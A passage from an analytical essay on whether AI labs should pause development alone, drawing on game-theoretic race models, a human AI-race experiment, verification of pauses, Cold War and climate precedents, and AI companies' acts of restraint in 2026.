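In this model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both states. A state that pauses keeps developing AI, more slowly but with no risk of causing a catastrophe. It can still win, so a pause here is closer to very careful development than to a real halt.

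If both states make the same choice, the leading state wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Each state then has two thresholds for C. Above the lower one it pauses if the other state pauses, and above the higher one it pauses even if the other races. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds for equal states are about 1.6 and 8.9. The next table shows what happens as one state pulls ahead.

| Chance that the state in front wins if both pause | Only a race is stable | Both racing or both pausing is stable | The leader pauses and the follower races | Only a joint pause is stable |
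|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | C above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | C above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |

Suppose each state considers a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe win is good. If the states are equally strong, they are in a stag hunt and can settle on a joint pause if they trust each other. If one is a 73% favourite to win, the weaker state would race even if the stronger one paused, because racing gives it the best chance of winning, and so both race. If one is an 88% favourite, it pauses even though the weaker state still races, because it will probably win even at the slower pace.

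Roussel and colleagues describe racing as the dominant outcome when the states are nearly level, but their formulas put the worst case at a slightly larger gap. Racing is the only stable outcome over the widest range of C when the favourite has about a 79% chance of winning. At those odds, it remains the only stable outcome until C passes 3.1. A lead of this size makes the follower desperate without making the leader feel secure.

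Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed then adds less to a state's certainty of winning. Lowering W to 0.7 instead reduces them to about 0.8 and 5.9, because a state that expects to share in the benefits of its rival's success has less reason to run a risk to prevent it.

The two models disagree about large leads because they treat winning differently. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states compete for one prize, and a state far enough ahead can slow down and still expect to win it. Fudenberg and Koh model a race with no finish, where every bit of lead keeps earning money. An executive who believes that the first lab to build superintelligence wins everything should therefore be more willing to slow down when far ahead than one who is thinking about next year's sales. Real labs have both motives, since they sell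 models every day and also talk about a decisive moment, so a clear lead alone is not enough to predict whether a lab will use it for safety.

### More rivals and more information about them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is high, winning depends more on capability than on skimping on safety. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

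If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team sets its safety level s to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 therefore leaves a 70% chance of disaster at full enmity (e = 1) and a 40% chance at e = 0.5.

More teams usually make things worse, because the best two are then likely to be closer together. More knowledge about capabilities can also make things worse. For μ = 2 and full enmity, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

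| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. If it doesn't know how close its rivals are, it has to plan for an average race, and with only two teams, the pressure in an average race is low enough for complete safety.

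Both results have exceptions. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of capability (μ) at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 4.7% to 4.0%. Knowing about each other can also make teams safer when enmity is low and capability matters little. With e and μ both at 0.5, two teams face a 78% risk if they know only their own capability and a 67% risk if they also know each other's.

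Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give another reason to worry about crowded races. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Consolidation can improve welfare in some of these environments. This gives some support to labs that want fewer competitors, though the largest labs have an interest in that conclusion.

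A lab that withdraws unilaterally leaves its rivals with one fewer competitor, which may slightly reduce the pressure on them to race. But the more rivals remain, the more likely it is that at least one of them will do the work the lab gave up.

### How people behaved in an experimental race

These models assume that players calculate well. The repeated race whose payoffs served as an example of deadlock was an experiment with real people, reported in July 2026. It grew out of a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which developers copy whatever strategy has been most successful. Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and the final prize is very large. Han and colleagues find that unsafe development is better for everybody if an unsafe developer's chance of a setback is below 33%. Above 33%, everyone does better if all are safe,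 but developers come to favour safety only above 78%, so they face a dilemma between those two thresholds.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of strangers play companies in an AI race online. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent earned 2.4 units, while the opponent earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

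A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their earnings, depending on the group. One who had chosen Unsafe half the time had half that chance. The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 2,888 choices by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They had also expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. The findings about rivals came from a later search for other patterns, so they are exploratory.

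The clearest pattern was that participants responded to their opponent's last move. The odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. For example, someone who chose Unsafe half the time after a safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after an unsafe one. Participants who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

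Participants who lagged chose Unsafe more often in some situations, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers left the first-round choice out of the analysis (p = 0.11). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Unsafe moves also create leads, so it is hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put someone ahead.

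The experiment provides modest evidence that restraint encourages restraint in return, but many participants still chose Unsafe after their opponent made a safe move. They also risked only their own earnings, a few pounds at most, so they did not have to consider whether an unsafe choice might harm their opponent or a bystander.

### Checking whether a rival has stopped

A lab can respond to a rival's last move only if it can see that move. In January 2026, Amodei agreed with Hassabis that he would prefer a pause if every competitor paused, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with that exchange and studies how the speed of detection affects two firms that can each stop for good.

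If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither will develop its technology past a certain point. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 2% if its rival's technology did not advance. The firm continues while the monthly risk of disaster is 1%. Once that risk reaches 2%, the firm can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and also prefer to stop. This reasoning fails if firms learn of a halt too slowly. A firm that stops alone may then face the disaster anyway before its rival reacts, and it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster occurs.

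Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm also suspects the other of being a type that never stops. With low trust, both race until disaster. With intermediate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. With high trust, there is very little chance that two sensible firms race forever. At intermediate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon learn of a rival's halt may prefer to wait for it instead of stopping first, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster detection makes stopping first safe enough again.

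The 2013 finding that information is dangerous, which this seems to contradict, concerns a different kind of information. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams learn how capable their rivals are before making a single choice. In the newer models, a firm learns whether its rival has kept going, and can respond. A lab that wants its restraint to spread should therefore let inspectors confirm that its training has stopped, but it need not reveal exactly how far the training had got.

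In one version of the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm develops new capabilities internally and deploys them after a fixed lag. Fudenberg and Koh assume that these capabilities bring no profit or danger, and are invisible to the rival, until they are deployed. A firm that secretly races can therefore build up a lead before anyone responds. With the earlier numbers and a constant hazard whenever capability is above safety, pacing survives a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time if the hazard is 0.9, but only about 0.09 if it is 0.6. If the hazard is 1.0 or higher, pacing survives any lag, because cheating is too dangerous to be worth it. Outside evaluators who work inside a lab, as METR might, would shorten the lag.

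A pause needs the most monitoring when the rivals are equally capable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between two countries. In its scenario, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and has less to copy as it closes the gap. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. The leader would then have much less time to respond to cheating, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

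The time to respond also shrinks during the pause. Computing power doubles every six months in Gan's example, so the later a country cheats, the less time it needs to reach the frozen frontier. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. An agreement is worthwhile for both sides only while the time to respond is at least 6.9 months, which limits it to about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also carry out matched and verified safety research during the pause, the agreement can last about 25 months.

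The exact dates depend on assumed values, and Gan calls them illustrative, but the general point also applies to labs. Two equally capable labs find it easier to agree on fair terms, but either could overtake the other within weeks of secretly resuming work. They may therefore need inspectors in place before they stop, whereas a lab with a long lead can stop first and arrange inspections afterwards.

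### What the models leave out

The players in these models care about their own profits, security or survival. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they also counted the losses to society. A lab that accepts a duty not to endanger strangers may have to stop even where racing is its best strategy in the model. An equilibrium can also be unjust. In the pacing profile, the leader waits while the follower races, so the leader gives up its lead to a firm that has not held back.

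Most of the models also assume that everyone knows who is ahead. Labs keep their best systems to themselves, so a lab can easily be wrong about this. In Roussel and colleagues' example with C = 2 and a rival that will race in any case, a state with an 88% chance of winning does better to pause, while a state level with its rival does better to race. A state that doesn't know which position it is in does better to pause only if it is at least 76% confident that it has the lead.

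Mistakes about position can lead to a pause as well as a race. Two equal states both pause if each believes it is the 88% favourite, and both race if each believes it is behind. Labs therefore have a reason to be careful with alarming claims about a rival's secret progress, which could start a race between two labs that would otherwise have slowed down.

Roussel and colleagues' model and the 2013 model leave out verification, since each player chooses only once and never checks on the other. The models that include verification represent it only as a delay or a price. They do not cover whether an inspector can tell a safety experiment from a capability experiment, or whether a lab would let a competitor's allies into its data centres.

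### What each view recommends in five cases

The four views give different weight to a lab's position. On one view, a lab must stop regardless of what its rivals do, and its position matters only to the extent that it affects how dangerous the lab's own work is. A lab whose models are well behind the frontier might not have to stop yet.

A lab's position matters most for the argument that a careful lab should stay in the race. In the earlier example, staying in made the world more dangerous if the careful lab had little chance of being first. The argument is therefore much stronger for a leader than for a follower or one lab among many.

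The reciprocity condition is easiest to apply when labs are evenly matched. A clear leader can hardly claim that a short halt would ruin it, and a follower that uses the halt to overtake the leader breaks the condition. The lab best placed to undertake a limited pause has a large enough lead to survive it and has rivals close enough to care what it does.

The table assumes that the lab's work is dangerous enough for the question to arise.

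| Case | Stop whatever rivals do | Keep going if more careful | Hold back only if rivals do | Stop first for a limited time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear leader | Stop | Go on for now, and save the lead for a pause near the point of danger | May go on if rivals do, but has little excuse for refusing a short halt | Halt for less than the length of the lead |
| Tie | Stop | Go on only if its system would be much safer than its rival's | Stop if the other lab stops, and work for an agreement | Halt briefly with inspectors present, and resume if the rival does not join |
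| Follower | Stop once its own work is dangerous | Usually stop, because it is seldom first and adds to the pressure | May go on while the leader does, but must not use the leader's halt to overtake it | Offer to join a leader's halt, since its own would put little pressure on the leader |
| Many rivals | Stop, even if others replace the work | Go on only with a good chance of being first | Stop once the other major labs do | Halt only if the closest rivals are likely to follow |
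| Rivals who cannot be verified | Stop | Go on, but do not count on having a lead | May go on, but must seek a way to verify restraint | Halt on a fixed schedule, and extend it only if rivals admit inspectors |

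## What happened when one side held back: earlier cases and experiments

Much of the disagreement over whether a lab should stop alone is about how much of its work rivals would do instead, and how likely they are to stop too. Scientists and governments have held back alone before, and economists have studied how others respond. The four historical cases below resemble the labs' position only in part, because none is a race between companies.

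### Physicists who tried to keep fission secret

In January 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard learned that scientists in Europe had split uranium atoms with neutrons. If each split atom released more neutrons, these could split other atoms in a chain reaction. Szilard had feared for years that such a reaction could power a bomb, so he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to continue their research but stop publishing it.

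According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by mid-March Szilard's colleagues at Columbia University and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had each found that fission does release neutrons. No other group was running this kind of experiment. Enrico Fermi, Columbia's leading nuclear physicist, had answered Szilard's first appeal with "Nuts!", but now agreed to ask the journal *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. Then Szilard learned that the French had just published their result.

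The number of neutrons each fission releases was more important, and it was still unpublished. On 31 March, Szilard's friends cabled Paris and proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, as did a competing group in Washington.

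Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community were behind it, and Fermi had written to him in February without mentioning secrecy. If others published first, his team might also struggle to raise money for its work on nuclear power. An American news agency had wrongly reported that physicists in Washington had already made the same discovery as the French, so it no longer seemed to be a secret. On 22 April, the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. By then, the Columbia group had given up and released its own papers.

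The Columbia physicists lost only a few weeks and perhaps some credit by holding back, but their restraint achieved nothing, because the French group, the only one that refused to hold back, could do all the work they had withheld. The French estimate prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

A second attempt at secrecy went better in 1940, when Columbia's physicists withheld their finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. The secrecy worked only because German physicists measured carbon themselves and got the wrong answer. They turned instead to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

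That June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks, American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive results. Breit promised that the withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates, so their authors would keep the credit. The war had also changed minds. France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier.

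This case resembles competition between labs in some ways. A few groups were competing for credit and money, and one refused to withhold its results partly because it expected the others to publish. However, the physicists shared an enemy, and nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal's office, which made the scheme easier to run. They also continued their research. A lab that withholds its methods but continues training makes a similar choice. It gives up much less than it would by halting, and may even protect its lead.

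### The American renunciation of biological weapons

In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons unconditionally. By then, both it and the Soviet Union had advanced programmes, according to Tucker and Mahan's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009). In 1972, countries began signing a convention that banned the development and production of such weapons. The Soviet Union joined and became one of the convention's three official custodians, but its leaders then secretly broke their promise and expanded their research, according to Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009).

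The Soviet Union therefore publicly followed the United States in renouncing biological weapons while secretly expanding its own programme. It is less clear that the American decision caused the expansion. *Biological Weapons in Soviet Union* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the secret decision to start a second generation of weapons to between 1969 and 1971. The new programme used genetic engineering to create new bacterial and viral strains, which might have attracted Soviet planners whatever Nixon did. If they would have built the same weapons anyway, the American halt did not add to the Soviet programme, and it still removed one of the two large programmes.

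The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons because it could rely on its nuclear weapons for deterrence. It also had reasons for stopping that did not depend on Soviet behaviour. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a cheap way to counter the American nuclear arsenal. By renouncing them, Nixon could imply that they were not worth having, although secret American trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. The government was also under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam.

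A lab that halts training has no comparable substitute for the product it gives up, so this case is little help in estimating what it would lose. The Soviet deception is more relevant. The convention had no inspectors, and much of the equipment for making biological weapons also has peaceful uses. A lab could similarly announce that it was joining a pause and continue training in secret.

### The Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests

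The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped his country's nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and urged the United States to join him. The halt was to last until the end of the year, but Gorbachev repeatedly extended it, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* recounts. He first extended it to March 1986, then promised to continue until the next American test. The United States tested on 10 April, and the Soviet news agency announced the next day that the moratorium was ending. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident later that month, Gorbachev extended it anyway, first to August and later to 1 January 1987.

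The United States never joined. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't* reports the White House's view that the country had to keep testing because nuclear weapons remained important to deterrence and the Soviets had made rapid gains. American officials also wanted measurements at the test sites. In a December 1985 statement held by the Reagan Library (1985), they pointed out that the president had already invited Soviet experts to measure an American test with their own instruments.

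In a secret memo from December 1986, five senior Soviet officials counted 23 American tests since the Soviet moratorium began and warned that continuing it might harm Soviet security (Wilson Center, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, 1986). But they also thought the moratorium had been politically valuable. To preserve that benefit, they proposed resuming only after the first American test of 1987 and testing about as often as before the halt. Diplomats told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that Gorbachev was under growing pressure from the military, which claimed to be falling behind.

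By September 1987, the Soviet Union had carried out 16 tests since its moratorium. That month the Soviet and US governments agreed to begin full-scale talks on ending nuclear tests, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium* reports. The moratorium may have helped bring about these talks, but relations between the two countries were improving in other ways too.

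This is the closest of the four cases to a limited pause. The Soviet Union did not resume testing until after the first American test of 1987, as the memo had proposed, so its pause lasted more than 18 months. The United States did not join the pause, but its 23 tests did not replace the Soviet ones either, because it had its own reasons for testing and would probably have done so anyway. A rival lab would gain more from such a pause than the United States did, since it could win the paused lab's customers.

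Gorbachev may have weakened his own offer by continuing the moratorium after the American test in April. He had said that a test would end it, and when he did not follow through, American officials had reason to think he would keep waiting without getting anything in return. A lab that repeatedly extends a pause while its rivals ignore it would create the same expectation.

### The reciprocal nuclear cuts of 1991

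On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in American nuclear forces and challenged the Soviet Union to make similar ones. Mikhail Gorbachev announced Soviet cuts eight days later. Bush added further cuts on 28 January 1992, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, responded the following day. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. The NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit, estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. No treaty covered these cuts, and the two sides could not verify each other's.

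This is close to the sequence of announced steps that Osgood recommended in 1962, and it was much more successful than the test moratorium. Moscow followed within days and did not replace the weapons it gave up. But by then the Soviet Union had survived an attempted coup in August and would break up in December, and the armies these weapons were meant to stop no longer faced each other across Germany. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, find that Moscow accepted for much the same reasons that Washington made the offer. Bush was also taking up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier (National Security Archive, 2016), so in a sense the United States was following the Soviet Union.

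Both sides gave up little in the cuts, and the United States gave up even less because it kept many warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage. A commercial equivalent would be two companies agreeing to drop a product that neither could still sell. Two labs that gave up their best models would sacrifice much more.

Gorbachev's reply in October 1991 included another halt to nuclear testing, this time for a year. The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. A similar offer had failed six years earlier, so the end of the Cold War probably mattered more in 1991 than the offer itself.

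### How one country's cuts can lead others to emit more

Climate economists have modelled in detail how restraint by one party can weaken restraint by others. In the model in Hoel's *Global environmental problems* (1991), every country benefits from the total cut in emissions but pays only for its own. Each further cut is worth less as emissions fall, so when one country cuts more, the others have less reason to cut.

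Suppose two countries each gain 12 − q from a further unit of cuts, where q is their combined cut so far. The cost of a country's next unit equals the number of units it has already cut. If each country considers only itself, it cuts until its gain from the next unit equals its cost. Each then cuts 4 units, since 12 − 8 = 4. If the first country raises its cut to 6, the second lowers its own to 3, since 12 − 9 = 3.

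| What the countries do | First country's cut | Second country's cut | Total cut | First country's net benefit | Second country's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each considers only itself | 4 | 4 | 8 | 56 | 56 |
| The first goes further alone | 6 | 3 | 9 | 49.5 | 63 |
| Both make the best equal cut | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 |

The first country cuts 2 more units and the second cuts 1 fewer, which offsets half of the extra cut (50% replacement), so total emissions still fall. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, explains that without negotiations, other countries' responses in this model never fully cancel the first country's extra cut.

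Negotiations can change this result. As van der Heijden and Moxnes (2000) note in *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment*, Hoel found that going first may then raise or lower total emissions. The example shows how it might raise them. At first, the second country would accept the equal cut, because it gets 57.6 with the deal and 56 without it. Once the first country commits to cutting 6 units whatever happens, the second gets 63 without a deal, so it will refuse the equal cut. A lab that halts indefinitely before talks begin may weaken its bargaining position in the same way. Setting a date to resume avoids much of this problem, because rivals can't count on the halt continuing if talks fail.

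AI labs may also respond differently from Hoel's countries. In the earlier example of two labs, stopping lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points if the rival continues and by 10 if the rival has stopped. One lab's halt would therefore give a rival that cared about the risk more reason to stop too, though the rival might still prefer the extra revenue.

Brandt argues that unilateral cuts can also change what others believe. If countries face similar but uncertain costs, one that discovers that cutting is cheap can show this by cutting. A lab that halted for three months and lost few customers would give its rivals similar evidence. But Brandt describes a curse of the initial mover, in which the country that goes first tends to be the one that expects the most from others, so it is likely to be disappointed. Suppose five labs put the chance that others will follow at 5%, 10%,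 20%, 30% and 35%, and the true chance is 20%. If a halt is worthwhile only above 33%, only the lab that estimated 35% will halt, and it will be wrong to do so. A lab should therefore lower its estimate if better-informed rivals have considered the same kind of halt and decided against it.

### Estimates of carbon leakage

When one country holds back, companies in other countries can take up the work it gives up, even if their governments don't respond. If a country charges for carbon emissions, its steelmakers may lose sales to foreign competitors, and investors may build the next plant abroad. The country's lower demand for coal and oil also makes these fuels cheaper elsewhere. If the country cuts 100 tonnes of emissions and emissions elsewhere rise by 20 tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 20%.

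*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) collects 25 modelling studies of schemes in which companies trade permits to emit. Estimates of the leakage rate, the share of a cut that is offset by higher emissions elsewhere, ranged from about −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. A negative rate means that emissions fell elsewhere too, for example because foreign companies adopted cleaner technology. At the mean rate, a cut of 100 tonnes reduces total emissions by 73 tonnes, while at 90% it reduces them by only 10.

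Trade records suggest lower leakage rates on the whole than the models do. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) studied 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median leakage rate was about 3%, but the average was 14% because a minority of cases had much higher rates. Small open economies and producers of basic metals were the most exposed. These figures cover only leakage through trade in manufactured goods, so they could miss some of the leakage that the models include.

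Leakage falls as more emitters join a scheme. Chen and colleagues found that the estimated rate drops by nearly 5 percentage points when a scheme covers another 10% of world emissions. One study they cite estimated leakage through lost competitiveness at 28% if the European Union acted alone and 3% if China joined. Leakage therefore depends heavily on whether the most important competitor takes part.

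Rivals would probably replace a larger share of a halted AI lab's sales than these averages suggest, and could do so quickly, because a business can switch to another lab's model far more easily than a steelmaker can move a plant. The lab's research may be harder to replace, because rivals may lack its staff or ideas and already use most of their own computing power. The climate studies are most useful here as evidence that replacement can be partial.

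### Experiments on leading by example

Public goods experiments test whether people follow someone who makes a sacrifice first. Each player receives tokens to keep or give to a common fund. A token given to the fund earns the giver less than a token kept, but it earns the group more. A selfish player gives nothing, although everyone would earn more if all gave everything.

In an influential 2007 experiment by Werner Güth and colleagues, groups of four played 16 rounds with 25 tokens each. Every token given to a shared fund paid 0.4 to each member, so the giver lost 0.6 while the other three gained 1.2 between them. In some groups, one member gave first and the others saw the amount before choosing their own.

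*The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (Moxnes and van der Heijden, 2003) studied restraint from harm, which is closer to the labs' problem. Twelve groups of five played ten rounds with a leader and ten without. When a leader set a good example, followers invested 15% less on average in an option that harmed the whole group. But the leaders were working for the researchers, who had told them to set a very good example, so the experiment does not show how many people would volunteer to lead this way.

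Van der Heijden and Moxnes had earlier run a similar experiment with real participants as leaders, in nine groups of five Norwegian students. Each student divided 20 tokens between two projects. A token in the harmful project paid its owner 0.7 but cost every member of the group 0.1, while a token in the harmless project paid its owner 0.4. Each student earned 4 per round if everyone chose the harmful project and 8 if everyone chose the harmless one. A student who chose the harmless project while the other four chose the harmful one earned nothing.

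A leader lost 0.2 by moving a token to the harmless project and gained 0.1 for every token a follower then moved. With four followers, the leader recovered the loss only if followers moved, on average, at least half a token each for every token the leader moved. The leaders had a significant effect on the followers. There was also some evidence that followers cared whether leading cost the leader anything, which supports the idea that a halt is more persuasive to rivals when it costs the lab more.

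Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, combined data from 14 studies, including those by Güth and colleagues and by Moxnes and van der Heijden. On average, leaders gave 60% of their tokens, followers gave 48%, and people in groups without a leader gave 38%. Contributions tended to fall over time in both kinds of group, but the benefit of having a leader lasted. Not every experiment found this benefit, and most groups had only three or four members.

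Leaders earned less than their followers, a result known as the leader's curse. If four people play Güth's game with 100 tokens each and give these average shares, the leader ends the round with 121.6 tokens and each follower with 133.6, compared with 122.8 for each member of a leaderless group. The leader does almost as well as without leadership, and the followers get most of the benefit. *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from another collection of studies. Followers gave about 79% of what the leader gave, and leaders were usually no worse off than the average player in a group without a leader.

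Gürerk and colleagues found that leaders raised contributions more by rewarding and punishing others than by setting a good example, and that adding a good example to rewards and punishments brought no further improvement. A lab has few ways to reward or penalise its rivals, but governments and large customers can do this to all labs.

These results are encouraging for a limited pause, and they agree with the AI race experiment, in which participants tended to copy their opponent's last move. There are also few frontier labs, just as there were few players in each group. But the players risked only small sums. A follower who gave nothing shared in the proceeds of the leader's gift to the fund but could not take the leader's place in a market. When a lab halts, a rival that carries on can also take that lab's customers and lead, so it has more reason not to follow.

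### When rivals followed

Rivals were more willing to follow when they had little to lose. In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to be rid of many of the nuclear weapons they gave up, but in 1985 the United States still wanted to test its weapons. Breit's scheme in 1940 let physicists keep the credit for their discoveries, which removed one of their main reasons for refusing to delay publication. Labs that compete for revenue are more like the United States in 1985 than either government in 1991, unless their leaders privately want to slow down and are continuing only because others are.

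Weart thinks the French might have taken the secrecy plan more seriously if Fermi or another leading physicist had written to them. By the same reasoning, a halt at a leading lab should persuade rivals more than a halt at a minor one, especially if the lab's chief executive contacts them directly and not only through the press.

Inspection mattered most when a party still wanted what it had promised to give up. The United States and Russia made large cuts to their nuclear arsenals in 1991 and 1992 without inspections, but the Soviet Union took advantage of the lack of inspections to build biological weapons in secret. A lab that promises not to train a more capable model still has strong reasons to want one, so the biological weapons case is probably the better guide to how much verification a pause would need.

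Competition for sales may make restraint harder than any of these cases suggests. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back, though scientific rivals may be able to. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. This is good evidence that competition can make a company less careful, but it does not show how a company responds to a rival's restraint, because Airbus had not held back.

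Four cases are also too few to give a success rate, and they are not a random sample. Historians write about dramatic attempts, while a company that quietly delays a product and finds that nobody follows may leave no public record. Three of the four cases involve the same two superpowers, and Gorbachev took part in two of them. Governments also choose when to go first. Nixon and Bush gave up weapons they could do without, so their experience probably understates what a lab would lose by halting the work its revenue depends on. The experiments mostly avoid this bias because researchers chose the leaders at random, but the participants were students playing for small sums.

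## What holding back cost AI companies in 2026, and how rivals responded

AI companies held back several times in 2026, and these cases are more direct evidence about rival labs than Cold War arsenals or student experiments. None of the companies stopped development altogether, but each gave up a customer, a release or some weeks of training. The last column of the table shows what rivals did next, whether or not they were responding to the restraint.

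| Month | What the company held back | For how long | What rivals did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic refused the Pentagon two uses of Claude | No end date | OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours |
| April | Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public | A safeguarded relative was on sale by November | OpenAI also gave some models to selected partners first |
| August | OpenAI halted some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Meta sped up |
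| September | OpenAI halted training of its most capable models | 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that month |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Until GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Anthropic and Google released new models |
| November | Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model | At least six weeks | OpenAI proposed common limits |

### The Pentagon contract

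When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon cut its use of the model. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours later, and concludes that if one company refuses on ethical grounds, another will step in.

OpenAI could step in quickly because it already had a comparable model to sell. It is less clear that OpenAI accepted the uses Anthropic had refused. Atlas Daily describes the deal as leaving broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. If that is right, Anthropic lost a customer without preventing any of the uses it objected to. If OpenAI's contract ruled out some of those uses in practice, the refusal may have achieved part of its purpose. Either way, the episode is a poor guide to what happens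 when a lab stops training, because research is harder to replace than sales.

The supply-chain risk label made this refusal more expensive than an ordinary lost sale, but Anthropic's revenue kept growing.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find thousands of unpatched security holes across every major operating system and browser. It judged the model too dangerous for public release and offered it to around forty companies instead. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the model on the day of the announcement. The restriction could still have given the chosen companies time to fix some of the holes.

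Anthropic gave up sales to everyone outside the programme and has not published an estimate of their value. By 9 November it was selling Claude Fable 5.2, which it described in its announcement as the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. It had therefore only postponed much of the income from such models.

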